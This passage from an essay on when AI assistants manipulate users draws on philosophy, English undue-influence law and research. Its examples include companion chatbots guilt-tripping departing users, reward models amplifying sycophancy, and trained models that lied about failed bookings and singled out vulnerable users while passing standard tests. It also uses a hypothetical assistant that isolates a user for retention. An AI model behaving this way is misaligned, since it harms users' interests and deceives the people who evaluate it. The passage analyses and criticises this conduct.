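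Version C does badly on both questions. If the operator had told Dana at the outset that the assistant would discourage her from consulting other people, because customers who rely on it alone are less likely to cancel, she would probably have called her sister more often. Some of the influence might have remained, as about half did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, so the answer to the first question is a matter of degree. The second question is easier to answer, because it is hard to imagine the operator agreeing to send that message.

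The test should ask what would have happened if the explanation had come before the influence took effect. If Dana heard it in the ninth month, she might shrug it off, because by then she trusted the assistant and no longer cared much what her sister thought. The influence would survive the explanation only because it had already worked. Salvi and colleagues observed something similar on a small scale. Before they told participants which books were sponsored, between 30 and 39 percent chose to keep their book over a dollar in cash. Afterwards, that share fell by only about 5 percentage points among those the chatbot had tried to persuade.

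Version B passes the test if only one message is explained, because that message contained a true and relevant fact and explaining it would change nothing. It fails if the whole trend is explained, because Dana could then ask for the arguments she had been missing, and resigning might look less attractive. The companion question is harder to apply because nobody was pursuing an aim they would want to hide. A reviewer could still ask whether the developer would be willing to tell Dana how her ratings had shaped the advice. If so, the fault is a failure to check rather than concealment.

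The test also flags some acceptable influence and misses some open pressure. A tutor's praise for a nervous student may stop working once he explains that he gives it to keep her going, though few people would call him manipulative. The companion question helps here, because he would be happy to tell her after the exam. It doesn't help with open pressure, because Janice's father could tell her exactly what he was doing and why, and she might still cancel the trip.

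## Third test: does it exploit a weakness or apply pressure?

Janice's father hid nothing from her, so if he manipulated her into cancelling her trip, he did it through pressure. He used guilt, which he could expect her to find hard to bear. In one of the earliest philosophical definitions of manipulation, Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that people attempt to manipulate someone when they try to influence that person's behaviour by deception, by pressure, or by playing on a supposed weakness. He then decided that pressure is manipulative only when the influencer aims it at a weakness that will stop the other person resisting, so his final definition includes only deception and playing on a supposed weakness.

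"Supposed" makes the definition depend on what the influencer believes about the weakness. A salesman who plays on a buyer's pride is attempting manipulation even if the buyer isn't proud. Rudinow's definition therefore avoids Klenk's complaint about definitions that depend on how alert the target is.

### Pressure that falls short of force

The patient whose doctor will be upset if he refuses a drug could still refuse it. Faden, Beauchamp and King call the doctor's influence manipulative because refusing would be awkward and difficult, though not overwhelmingly so. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver argued in 1992 that influence becomes manipulative when the influencer stops trying mainly to convince the other person in good faith, and deliberately puts pressure on what seem to be the "manipulable features" of that person's motives. It becomes coercion when the incentive is so strong that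 nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist.

Small pressures can also wear people down. In *Draining the Will to Make the Sale* (2017), Michael Cholbi draws on ego depletion, the theory that willpower runs low with use. People whose willpower has run low may form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. Cholbi argues that marketing which takes advantage of this is wrong for the same reason as spiking someone's drink.

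Ego depletion is doubtful, since a large replication in 2016 found that the effect was very small or absent. A reply to Cholbi, *Manipulation, character, and ego depletion*, adds that even if the effect is real, the experiments do not show that character stops mattering when people are worn out. But nagging can work without ego depletion, because someone may agree to the tenth request simply to avoid an eleventh. Noggle would call this weakness of will, though it may be a sensible way to get some peace. An assistant can make the same suggestion every day without tiring or feeling embarrassed, and a reviewer who reads one polite reminder can't tell how many came before it.

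### Two halves with nothing in common

Defining manipulation as deception or pressure covers many cases but doesn't explain why the two belong together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this a drawback of such definitions. It is also a practical problem, because a reviewer who encounters an unfamiliar tactic can only compare it with a list.

Philosophers have tried to identify what forms of manipulation have in common. Greenspan suggests that manipulation combines elements of coercion and deception, but people can apply peer pressure without creating a false belief, and misdirect someone without applying pressure. Marcia Baron looks instead to the manipulator's character, describing manipulativeness as a vice of excess in how, and how much, one tries to influence others. The opposite vice is doing too little, such as failing to stop a drunk friend from driving home. However,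 someone who keeps offering sound arguments after being asked to stop is also excessive, but seems more tiresome than manipulative.

Not all manipulation exploits a weakness, because people can be deceived by believing a usually reliable adviser, which is not a weakness. Anne Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition of manipulation often matters less than identifying what made people suspect it and asking whether that feature is objectionable. For pressure and weakness, this means asking what the weakness is, where it came from and how the influencer uses it.

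### Where the weakness came from

Some users are already vulnerable when they first talk to an assistant. They may be grieving, deep in debt or afraid of rejection. Desperation of this kind makes people easier to pressure, because they are less able to absorb another loss.

Other weaknesses develop within the relationship. A user may become attached to an assistant, lose the habit of deciding without it, or drift away from friends who used to give advice. Some tactics create weaknesses directly, as when gaslighting leaves people more open to further manipulation. An assistant that encourages a user's isolation has done something objectionable even if no one then exploits that isolation. Reliance and closeness can also grow out of months of good help. That isn't objectionable, but it gives the assistant more power over the user and more reason to be careful.

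People also respond to kindness, stay to hear the end of a story, and dislike disappointing someone who has helped them. These are ordinary parts of getting on with others. Greenspan argues that we are right to let other people's reactions affect how we value our options, but that others can abuse the power this gives them. Treating such responsiveness as a weakness would make all friendliness suspect, and could also be condescending. When the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller described many sales practices as manipulative, their critic Sarah Skwire replied that they did so because they thought the customers' choices too irrational to explain any other way.

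### When adapting becomes exploiting

A good assistant adapts to its users. It should probably be gentler with someone whose husband has just died, and briefer with someone who is exhausted. Comfort works only on people who need it, so influence can depend on a weakness without exploiting it. Greenspan describes a friend who cheers up a melancholy person by bringing up the good things in their life. The friend doesn't announce the plan, because that might ruin it, but Greenspan considers this well within what we allow friends to do.

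Whether influence exploits a weakness depends on what the influencer uses the weakness for. Suppose a user who is frightened about money asks about a high-interest loan at two in the morning. If the assistant notices the fear and suggests comparing lenders after some sleep, it has adapted to the fear and left the user better placed to decide. If it uses the fear to get an immediate signature, it has exploited the fear, even if the loan later proves affordable, because the user might have refused when calm.

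Exploitation can be harder to see when it happens over months. An assistant could comfort a lonely user every evening and never ask about the neighbour who keeps inviting them to dinner. Every reply would be kind, and the user would go on needing the assistant. The user's continued loneliness doesn't prove exploitation. It is more informative to see how the assistant responds when the user starts to rely on it less, by asking somebody else, trying a task alone, or ending the conversation.

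### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines the last of these. Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or partners, and most earn money from advertising, subscriptions or paid extras, so they benefit financially from longer conversations. The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, 11.5 to 23.2 percent contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to include one.

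They then tested six popular apps. The language model GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot, and said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies to the goodbye from each app, and two coders classified them. Across five of the apps, the coders judged 37.4 percent of the replies manipulative, with rates from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, produced none. Most of the other apps had rates of at least 25 percent, but Flourish's result suggests that such replies are avoidable.

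To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then send it a prewritten goodbye. The chatbot gave either a neutral reply or one of five replies modelled on those in the apps. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

| Tactic | Example from the experiment | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time spent after goodbye | Average messages sent after goodbye |
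|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral reply | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
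| Restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3% | – | – |

All five tactics kept people talking longer than the neutral reply did, but even the most effective added less than a minute and a half. The participants said goodbye because the experiment required it, so they may have been in less of a hurry than people who actually need to leave.

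Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. Curiosity explained much of the response to the promise of "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages after every tactic. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied again after a manipulative message. About three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43 percent were polite about it. One person, whose chatbot had just described grabbing them by the arm, offered to come back "after 8:00 pm".

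These results fit Rudinow's definition poorly. The most effective tactic relied on curiosity, and many people stayed to be polite. Neither is a weakness in any ordinary sense. If the word were stretched to cover them, a novelist who ends a chapter on a cliffhanger would also be playing on a weakness. The apps seem objectionable because they used ordinary sociability against people who had just made clear they wanted to go.

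The researchers also compared goodbyes after five and fifteen minutes of conversation and found no difference, but they tested only the "one more thing" message. They think guilt might work better after a longer or more intimate relationship. Nobody in these experiments had known the chatbot for months, so the results can't show whether "I need you" would be more effective on someone who had.

In a final experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the replies and judged the company behind it. Replies that used restraint or emotional neglect made people much more likely to say they would stop using the app. The promise of one more thing did not, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that relied on complaints and cancellations to find its worst messages would therefore probably remove the first two kinds but keep the promise of one more thing, which held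 people longest.

### The terms of a relationship

A host at the door also says "You're leaving already?", and hardly anyone minds. Greenspan's account explains why the same words can be acceptable from one speaker and not from another. She thinks manipulation, when it is wrong, is wrong because it sets up unfair terms of social exchange, "something on the order of price-fixing". Manipulators take more than their fair share of power over someone else's choice, by deception or by other means. This also offers an answer to the problem of the two halves, since deception and pressure are both ways of taking that power.

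One of Greenspan's examples is a visibly agitated colleague who catches people just before class to seek approval for administrative plans. After a while they see through it and stop agreeing on the spot. Greenspan thinks they still have grounds for complaint, because the colleague has introduced an irrelevant distraction into their thinking, even if they can resist it.

The terms can also permit manipulation. We let teachers motivate us and friends cheer us up, and we may forgive an employee who indirectly steers a boss who never listens to open suggestions. But such permission has limits. Greenspan imagines that Ulysses has himself tied to the mast so that he can't follow the sirens, and his crew mutinies while he is tied up, using the power he gave them for a different purpose than he intended.

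She also warns that some manipulation depends on nobody spelling out what the relationship is. This is a particular danger with an assistant, because a user may confide in it as a friend while a business runs it as a subscription service. On Greenspan's account, we should look for the terms of the relationship, but we can't get them from the account itself. Courts have had to work out such terms for other relationships of trust, often after years of dealings and with no witness to what happened in private.

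### How English courts judge relationships of trust

English law allows a court to cancel a gift or contract obtained by undue influence. The leading modern judgment is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), known as *Etridge (No 2)*. It decided eight appeals about wives and their husbands' debts, and in most of them the wife had offered her home to a bank as security. Lord Nicholls distinguished two kinds of unacceptable conduct. One is open pressure, such as an unlawful threat. The other is taking unfair advantage of influence gained over someone through a relationship, which can happen without any particular act of persuasion. The courts have also protected vulnerable people from exploitation where there was no special trust, and Lord Nicholls declined to offer a single test for all these cases.

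The person who complains normally has to prove undue influence, but they can shift the burden by proving two things:

1. They placed trust and confidence in the other party, or the other party gained ascendancy over them.
2. The transaction calls for explanation, because the ordinary motives of people in that relationship don't readily account for it.

The court may then infer undue influence unless the other party produces evidence against it. For some relationships, including doctor and patient or solicitor and client, the complainant doesn't have to prove the trust. The second requirement keeps the presumption from applying too widely. Without it, as Lord Nicholls observed, a child's Christmas present to a parent would be suspect. Transactions that are worse for the vulnerable person need better explanations.

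The classic case is *Allcard v. Skinner* (1887), which the Court of Appeal decided, about a woman who had joined a religious sisterhood and given it her property. The judges found no improper pressure beyond what came with the sisterhood's rules and her vows, but Lord Justice Lindley thought she could not resist that pressure while it lasted. Lord Justice Bowen held that those with such influence may not keep a gift unless the giver had a "full and free opportunity for counsel and advice outside". The woman still lost, because she had waited too long after leaving the sisterhood to ask for her property back.

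In *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002), the England and Wales Court of Appeal applied the same principle to a much smaller household. Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher in his seventies, relied on a neighbour, Susan Osborn, who shopped for him and brought him meals. He offered her his savings several times, and she eventually accepted £297,005, almost 92 percent of his liquid assets. The trial judge believed that the gift was Pritler's own idea and that Osborn had not pressed him. The appeal judges still set it aside. Nobody had told him how large the gift was, or that cashing in his investments would leave him with a tax bill of nearly £50,000, and he had received no advice. Even if Osborn had done nothing wrong, she had to show that he gave the money after full, free and informed thought.

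The usual way to show this is to prove that the giver had independent advice, but such advice isn't conclusive. Lord Nicholls pointed out that people may understand exactly what they are doing and still be under someone's influence. The court has to decide whether the advice freed the giver from that influence.

The law also places duties on some third parties. *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)*, decided by the UK Supreme Court in 2025, concerned a woman whose partner had persuaded her to take out a joint mortgage, £39,500 of which was to pay off his own debts. The court held that a bank must take precautions whenever more than a trivial part of such a loan pays one partner's debts. It rejected a test that weighed the circumstances of each loan, partly because a lender cannot judge how much pressure there is within a couple. The precautions are fairly cheap steps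 to make sure the vulnerable partner understands the risk.

### Dana's version C, by analogy

This law deals with gifts, loans and contracts, so applying it to Dana is only an analogy, not a claim about her legal rights. It is useful because it starts with the whole relationship and then requires the more powerful party to account for its results.

The trust is easy to establish, because after 200 conversations Dana discusses her decisions only with the assistant. It is harder to say what calls for explanation. Dana stopped consulting her sister and her colleague just as she was making one of the largest decisions of her career, and that does need explaining. The subscription doesn't, if the price is reasonable, because it resembles a solicitor's ordinary fee. The resignation may not either, since teachers resign every year and the operator gained nothing from it directly.

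This happened in version A too, but there the operator would have a good answer, because the transcripts would show balanced advice and no attempt to keep her from asking others. In *Hammond*, Sir Martin Nourse was prepared to assume that the recipient of a gift could sometimes give the necessary explanation personally, and the assistant in version A did something similar. In version B, the operator could show that nobody had discouraged her from seeking advice, but not that she had been fully informed.

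In version C, the transcripts would make things worse for the operator. The operator could perhaps defend one remark about the sister if Dana had described years of belittling comments, but that would not explain why the assistant discouraged her from asking anyone else. The operator also could not point to independent advice, because the assistant had spent months talking Dana out of seeking it. One telephone call to her sister in the ninth month would be a weak defence, since by then Dana had heard many times that her sister didn't understand her.

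Version C also fits the idea of exploiting a weakness, though Dana didn't have this weakness at the start, when she had two people to talk to. The assistant helped to isolate her, and the operator then profited from her isolation. A court can order someone to return £297,005, but nobody can restore the nine months of conversations she missed with her sister, and the school may have filled her job. The precautions that the law requires of banks are therefore a better model for an assistant than the remedy. The assistant should have encouraged Dana to get a second opinion before she resigned.

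## Must a manipulator intend it?

In version C, the operator wanted Dana to stop consulting other people and had the assistant discourage her from consulting them. In version B, nobody had a plan for her, but she ended up with a lopsided picture of a major decision. Whether B was manipulation depends on what a manipulator has to intend, and many definitions are demanding. On Noggle's 1996 account, for example, manipulators try to move people away from what the manipulators themselves regard as ideal.

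Even human manipulators often want people to do something without wanting them to reason badly about it. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives the example of a cafeteria manager who arranges the food to promote healthy choices. The manager wants students to eat salad, and if they take it without thinking, that is only a side effect. A manager who also hoped they would choose for bad reasons would seem no more manipulative.

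### Recklessness and hidden motives

Marcia Baron sets a lower standard. In her view, it is enough to aim to get other people to do what one wants while being reckless about the means. Manipulators need not even be aware that they have this aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. The presents seem to be an attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, but Joan doesn't consciously intend that. Manne suggests that people can even behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to.

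If Joan isn't manipulating anybody, the same must be true of young children, who can behave manipulatively before they can form complicated plans, and of adults for whom manipulation has become a habit. It seems more natural to say that these people do manipulate others but are less to blame for it.

Baron and Manne relax the requirement of intent but keep it, since Joan has a motive even if she doesn't know about it. If the assistant in version B had anything like an aim, it was to get good ratings from Dana, and her resignation was a by-product. So on Baron's definition, the assistant might have manipulated Dana into pressing a thumbs-up button but not into leaving her job, which is what matters to her.

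### Influence that is careless about reasons

Klenk thinks that what manipulators have in common is something they fail to do. They choose a method of influence because it works, not because it reveals reasons to the other person. To avoid manipulating someone, an influencer has to meet two conditions:

1. If the method had not revealed reasons to the person, the influencer would have chosen a different method.
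2. The method the influencer chooses does reveal reasons to the person.

Influence is manipulative if it fails either condition. For example, suppose a politician who doesn't care about the environment gives voters good arguments for protecting it because the voters care about it. The arguments reveal reasons, but the politician fails condition 1 because they would have dropped the arguments if something else had won more votes. For Klenk, a method reveals reasons if it makes people more likely to do what their reasons support because they recognise those reasons. A picture or a display of emotion can do this, so on this account influence can be legitimate without being an argument.

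Manipulators can plan carefully and still be careless about whether their target sees any real reasons. Klenk's example in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022) is Iago, who schemes cleverly against Othello. Klenk compares this carelessness to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

The account is broad. Klenk accepts that lovers manipulate each other, and that parents manipulate small children, often without doing anything wrong. Whether manipulation is wrong depends on whether the setting calls for persuasion instead. So even if the assistant manipulated Dana in this sense, we would still have to show that she was entitled to persuasion.

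On Klenk's account, influencers who care about their method need not also care whether the outcome is good for the other person. For example, a marketer can put up a poster listing a medicine's actual benefits without caring about the goals of everyone who walks past. By the same reasoning, the developer of a commercial assistant can want subscription income without manipulating users, as long as it would not switch to a less informative method that earned more.

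Klenk admits that the idea of revealing reasons needs more work. In version B, each fact revealed a reason to resign, but the selection of facts over nine months hid reasons to stay. The verdict depends on whether the "method" is a single message or the whole pattern of selection.

It is also unclear whether a program can be careless, since we don't usually call something careless if it could never have cared. But condition 1 is about what would have happened in other circumstances, and Klenk suggests that causal models could test such claims. For an assistant, we could ask whether it would have given one-sided facts if those had earned better ratings. In version B, it did. In version A, the answer depends on how the developer trained it. If it gave balanced answers only because Dana liked them, it fails condition 1 even though every reply in the transcript is good. That is a strange verdict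 on version A, but a useful warning about how the same assistant might treat the next user.

### Can a program manipulate anyone?

Suppose an algorithm tests different notifications and layouts and keeps the ones that make people stay longer on a website. It may well settle on features that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Philosophers disagree about whether to call this manipulation.

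Some would say that manipulation requires intent, so the algorithm doesn't manipulate anybody. This keeps the meaning of the word clear, but users could have the same complaint whether the features came from an algorithm or a designer. Others would drop the intent requirement. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* gives a counterexample in which someone unintentionally gives Daniel a sudden desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a former relationship. This bypasses Daniel's reasoning, but the person hasn't manipulated him.

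In *Manipulative Machines* (2022), Pepp, Sterken and colleagues tentatively favour changing our concept of manipulation to make better sense of what machines do. The Cardiff article, which summarises their argument, is optimistic that a revised concept can include the algorithm and exclude Daniel's case. One plausible difference is that the effect on Daniel was an accident, whereas the algorithm sends a notification because similar ones worked before. Sven Nyholm speaks more cautiously of "manipulation-like" influence.

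In a 2022 chapter, Klenk avoids the question by asking whether a person's behaviour was manipulated, not whether anything manipulated them. Whatever was wrong with how Othello came to his beliefs would still be wrong if Iago turned out to be a cyborg. Klenk proposes that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. To apply this to Dana, we would have to know what the assistant owed her, which again raises the problem of the terms of the relationship.

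The fault may also lie with a designer who took too little care to prevent manipulative influence. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing intention to an AI system on the basis of its designers' intentions, the product's purpose, the user's intention or the system's foreseeable effects. It compares the last of these to negligence. In version C, the operator's purpose is enough to attribute intention. In version B, the only possible basis is the system's effects, so the answer depends on whether a developer could have foreseen them. This approach is the most practical for anyone writing rules, because a designer can take precautions even if philosophers never agree on whether machines can have intentions.

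### How training on approval can produce a pattern nobody chose

To train an assistant on approval, a developer first asks people to pick the better of two replies, or collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. A second program, called a reward model, often learns to predict these judgments and scores each new reply. The developer then adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring replies more common. If replies that tell people what they want to hear win slightly more approval, they will score slightly higher and the adjustment will make them more common, even if nobody decided that the assistant should give them.

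Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes agreement with a user's mistake more common. In their idealised model, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr), then rescales the results to add up to one. Here r is the reply's score, and β measures how hard the developer optimises for the score. Agreement becomes more common exactly when, among the original model's replies, those that agree with the mistake have a higher average e^(βr) than those that correct it. When β is small, this means that the agreeing replies have a higher average score.

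A small preference among raters can make a model much more likely to agree with a mistake. Suppose a model originally agrees with a certain mistake 20 percent of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing reply in 60 percent of comparisons. If the replies are otherwise identical, the usual method of turning comparisons into scores gives agreement a fixed bonus. Each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5. At β = 1 the model agrees 27 percent of the time, and at β = 5 about 65 percent.

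To see how common such bonuses are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies per question and scored them with publicly available reward models. For roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers kept the highest-scoring of several replies from a model, agreement rose on those questions but fell on the majority, where correcting replies had scored higher. Training on approval therefore doesn't always make a model more sycophantic.

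They also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is stronger when the person who asks the question also rates the reply, because that person may share the mistake. Dana was in this position whenever she rated an answer about her own plans.

### From simulated users to a real release

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already studied how far training for user approval might push a model's behavior. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Their 128,000 starting prompts covered therapy-style conversations, travel booking, advice about harmful actions, and politics.

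At first, every simulated user rewarded some kind of bad behaviour, and the model learned it within a few rounds of training. In the booking task, the tool failed and users tended to give bad ratings if the model mentioned the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. When users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying smoking, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

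The researchers then made the therapy-style conversations more realistic by having only 2 percent of users reward harmful replies. The model learned to identify these users from descriptions of traits such as gullibility or dependence on the chatbot. It encouraged their harmful behaviour and treated everyone else properly. It scored about the same as before training on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

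Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to remedy the problem, even when they made up 75 percent of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and instead discouraged users from taking the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

These experiments show what a model can learn from ratings that reward bad behaviour, but they don't measure how often real users give such ratings. The researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable and acknowledge that the setup for harmful advice was unrealistic. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much further. The experiments therefore provide no direct evidence of a drift over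 nine months like the one in version B.

A milder problem reached real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. OpenAI had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

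Before the release, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

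OpenAI's explanation is its own early assessment, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. OpenAI also doesn't report that its model singled out vulnerable people, which Williams and colleagues' model did. But it does describe releasing a model with a harmful tendency that it says it never intended.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions in which many users thought sycophancy was a deliberate business decision to keep them engaged. Users named training on human feedback as the main cause in only about 0.05 percent of the discussion. One user instead quoted earlier instructions that told the model to match the user's "vibe". Instructions like these could encourage flattery even if their author only wanted a friendly tone.

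Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting points from the reward when a reply agrees with a false belief, by just enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but they haven't tested whether it preserves the benefits of training better than cruder penalties do. The method also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when a reply agrees only by what it chooses to mention. A blunter correction could also stop a model from revising its answers when it should. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) presents preliminary evidence that reducing users' influence on a model can have this effect. If Dana had shown the assistant signed orders from her first customers, it should have given a more optimistic assessment of her business.

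After these findings, a developer could hardly claim that a problem like the one in version B was unforeseeable. Developers may still have good reasons to use ratings, since a thumbs-down often identifies a bad answer. But a developer that rewards approval without checking what else the reward encourages is careless, even if it only wants users to be satisfied. Operators have a similar responsibility for their instructions. A developer that knows an operator is using its model as in version C shares the blame if it does nothing.

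### Four things to ask about a system

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It doesn't combine these into a single definition, because each is hard to measure and researchers disagree about which are necessary.

| Axis | What it means | How to look for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
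| Incentives | Changing the person would increase the system's reward in training | Map causes and effects, and look for a path from the system's actions to its reward that runs through the person | The system may never act on the incentive |
| Intent | The system seems to reason or plan about how its behaviour will serve an objective | Change what the behaviour achieves and see whether the system adapts | Nobody has an agreed measure |
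| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them | Ask people, or test how well they understand the system | People may be wrong, and asking may prompt them to say yes |
| Harm | The person would have been better off without the system's action | Estimate how the person would have changed anyway | Someone has to decide which changes are bad |

Carroll and colleagues use "intent" without implying that a system has a mind, and they stress that designers remain responsible for safety. They include intent as an axis to separate systematic patterns from accidents. A system may do something covert and harmful once by chance while it is learning, and without the intent axis this could count as manipulation.

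They think manipulation probably has to be covert, and they classify open influence that a person doesn't accept as coercion. Janice's case counts against both claims. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman also mention guilt trips in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023). They treat covertness as a useful but sometimes misleading sign of manipulation.

Judging whether an assistant harmed a user requires something to compare the outcome with. Not every change in a user is harm, so Carroll and colleagues discuss estimating how people would have changed without the system. But without the assistant, Dana might have spent those months talking to her sister or using a competitor's assistant, and someone would have to choose which alternative to use for the comparison.

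In version B, the incentive is clear and the influence was largely covert, but intent and harm are uncertain. In version C, the operator's intent is clear as well. Of the four axes, incentives are the most useful to a developer. Carroll and colleagues expect training incentives to cause a significant part of the manipulation that systems learn in practice, and a developer can change those incentives without first settling questions of intent, covertness or harm.

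### What to observe in place of intent

An assessor can begin with the training records, which should show what the developer rewarded and whether users' ratings counted. A system might not act on an incentive, so the assessor should also check whether the incentive shapes its advice. For example, the assessor can test the same assistant with a simulated Dana whose situation is identical but who gives higher ratings to arguments for staying. If the assistant gradually becomes as enthusiastic about teaching as it was about leaving, its advice is following her ratings and not the facts of her case.

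An operator's instructions are the most direct evidence of a human aim. An instruction to discourage users from seeking other advice would answer most of our questions about version C. But the lack of one doesn't show that an assistant isn't manipulative, because version B had no such instruction.

Many models can also write out their reasoning before they reply. Williams and colleagues read the reasoning of a model they had trained to exploit vulnerable users. It nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. Quite often it openly favoured manipulating users for the users' own benefit. The researchers caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply. A stated plan to manipulate is therefore a good reason to investigate, but kind-sounding reasoning is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

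The assessor can also see what happens after someone points out the pattern. If Joan's relatives told her how the presents made them feel and she kept sending more, it would be harder to believe that she meant no harm. An assistant's response is less informative. When Williams and colleagues confronted their model about its behaviour, it tended to either refuse to continue the conversation or admit that it was tailoring its replies. An admission doesn't show that the behaviour will stop, and an assistant may not carry a correction into the next conversation.

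How the people in charge respond is better evidence. OpenAI withdrew its update within days of releasing it, which supports its claim that it never wanted a sycophantic model. If the developer in version B learned how one-sided the assistant's advice to Dana had become and left the training unchanged, it could no longer call the imbalance in later conversations an oversight.

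## Does the user's consent or later approval settle it?

Whoever is responsible for Dana's assistant could defend it without mentioning intent. In version D, she asked for the pressure. In every version, the change may have been good for her, and she is glad about it.

### She asked for it

Consent matters in version D. A friend who told Dana every week to resign would be a nuisance unless she had asked him to. She also knew the assistant was giving her only one side, so she could allow for that, which she couldn't do in version B.

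But the request has to be her own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation invalidates a patient's consent, and the same should apply here. Dana asked early on, when the assistant had had little chance to influence her. The same request in the eighth month of version B would mean much less, because the one-sided facts might have prompted it. Even one conversation can affect what people ask for. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people who used a language model as a thinking partner shifted their priorities towards personal concerns, although nobody had set the model up to name values or argue for a position. The shift was strongest right after the conversation and had receded by the next task. An assistant that receives a request like Dana's could therefore ask the user to confirm it another day.

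Consent also covers only what the person agreed to. Dana's request covers repeated reminders and one-sided arguments for resigning, but not invented facts about the school's finances or remarks that put her off talking to her sister. If the operator earned a commission on business loans, she would have to know that too, because she agreed to pressure for her own purposes, not the operator's. A vague request authorises less, so "Push me to be braver" would not justify a nine-month campaign to make her leave teaching.

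Suppose Dana tells the assistant in the fifth month to stop. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a similar problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice, who has health problems, asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, but later tells it to forget that and order fast food. It is unclear which request the assistant should respect. Dana's case is just as hard to settle, because she had warned the assistant that fear might be behind her wish to stay, and the same fear might be behind her request to stop.

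*Beyond History* (Weimer 2009) discusses an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele that supports obeying the later request. An addiction specialist deliberately makes herself addicted to heroin to study the experience. She then decides the experiment is too dangerous, but she can't get rid of the desire. Although she chose the addiction freely, she no longer governs herself. Mele concludes that people keep a desire autonomously only if they can shed it or don't rationally judge that they should. By analogy, Dana's consent at the start doesn't justify leaving her without a way out later.

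Some philosophers go further and hold that people under severe constraint are not autonomous even if they freely chose that constraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) gives the objection that autonomy would then belong only to people whose way of life the theorist finds acceptable. An assistant can avoid this dispute by letting users withdraw their consent.

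So the assistant should stop when Dana tells it to. It could remind her once of what she said about fear, but should then accept her answer. If stopping is a mistake, she can restart the arrangement with one message. An assistant that overruled her would be much harder to correct, since it could dismiss every later objection as more fear. Users who want to bind themselves more firmly could ask the assistant to wait a day before acting on an instruction to stop, though a six-month delay would be harder to justify.

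Dana's silence is weak evidence that she still consents, because months of pressure may have worn her down or changed whether she wants it to stop. The assistant should check from time to time that she still wants the pressure. Before she sends a resignation letter, it should also give her the case for staying that it had left out at her request. Version D is defensible if the assistant does both, but her original request alone doesn't justify it.

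### It did her good

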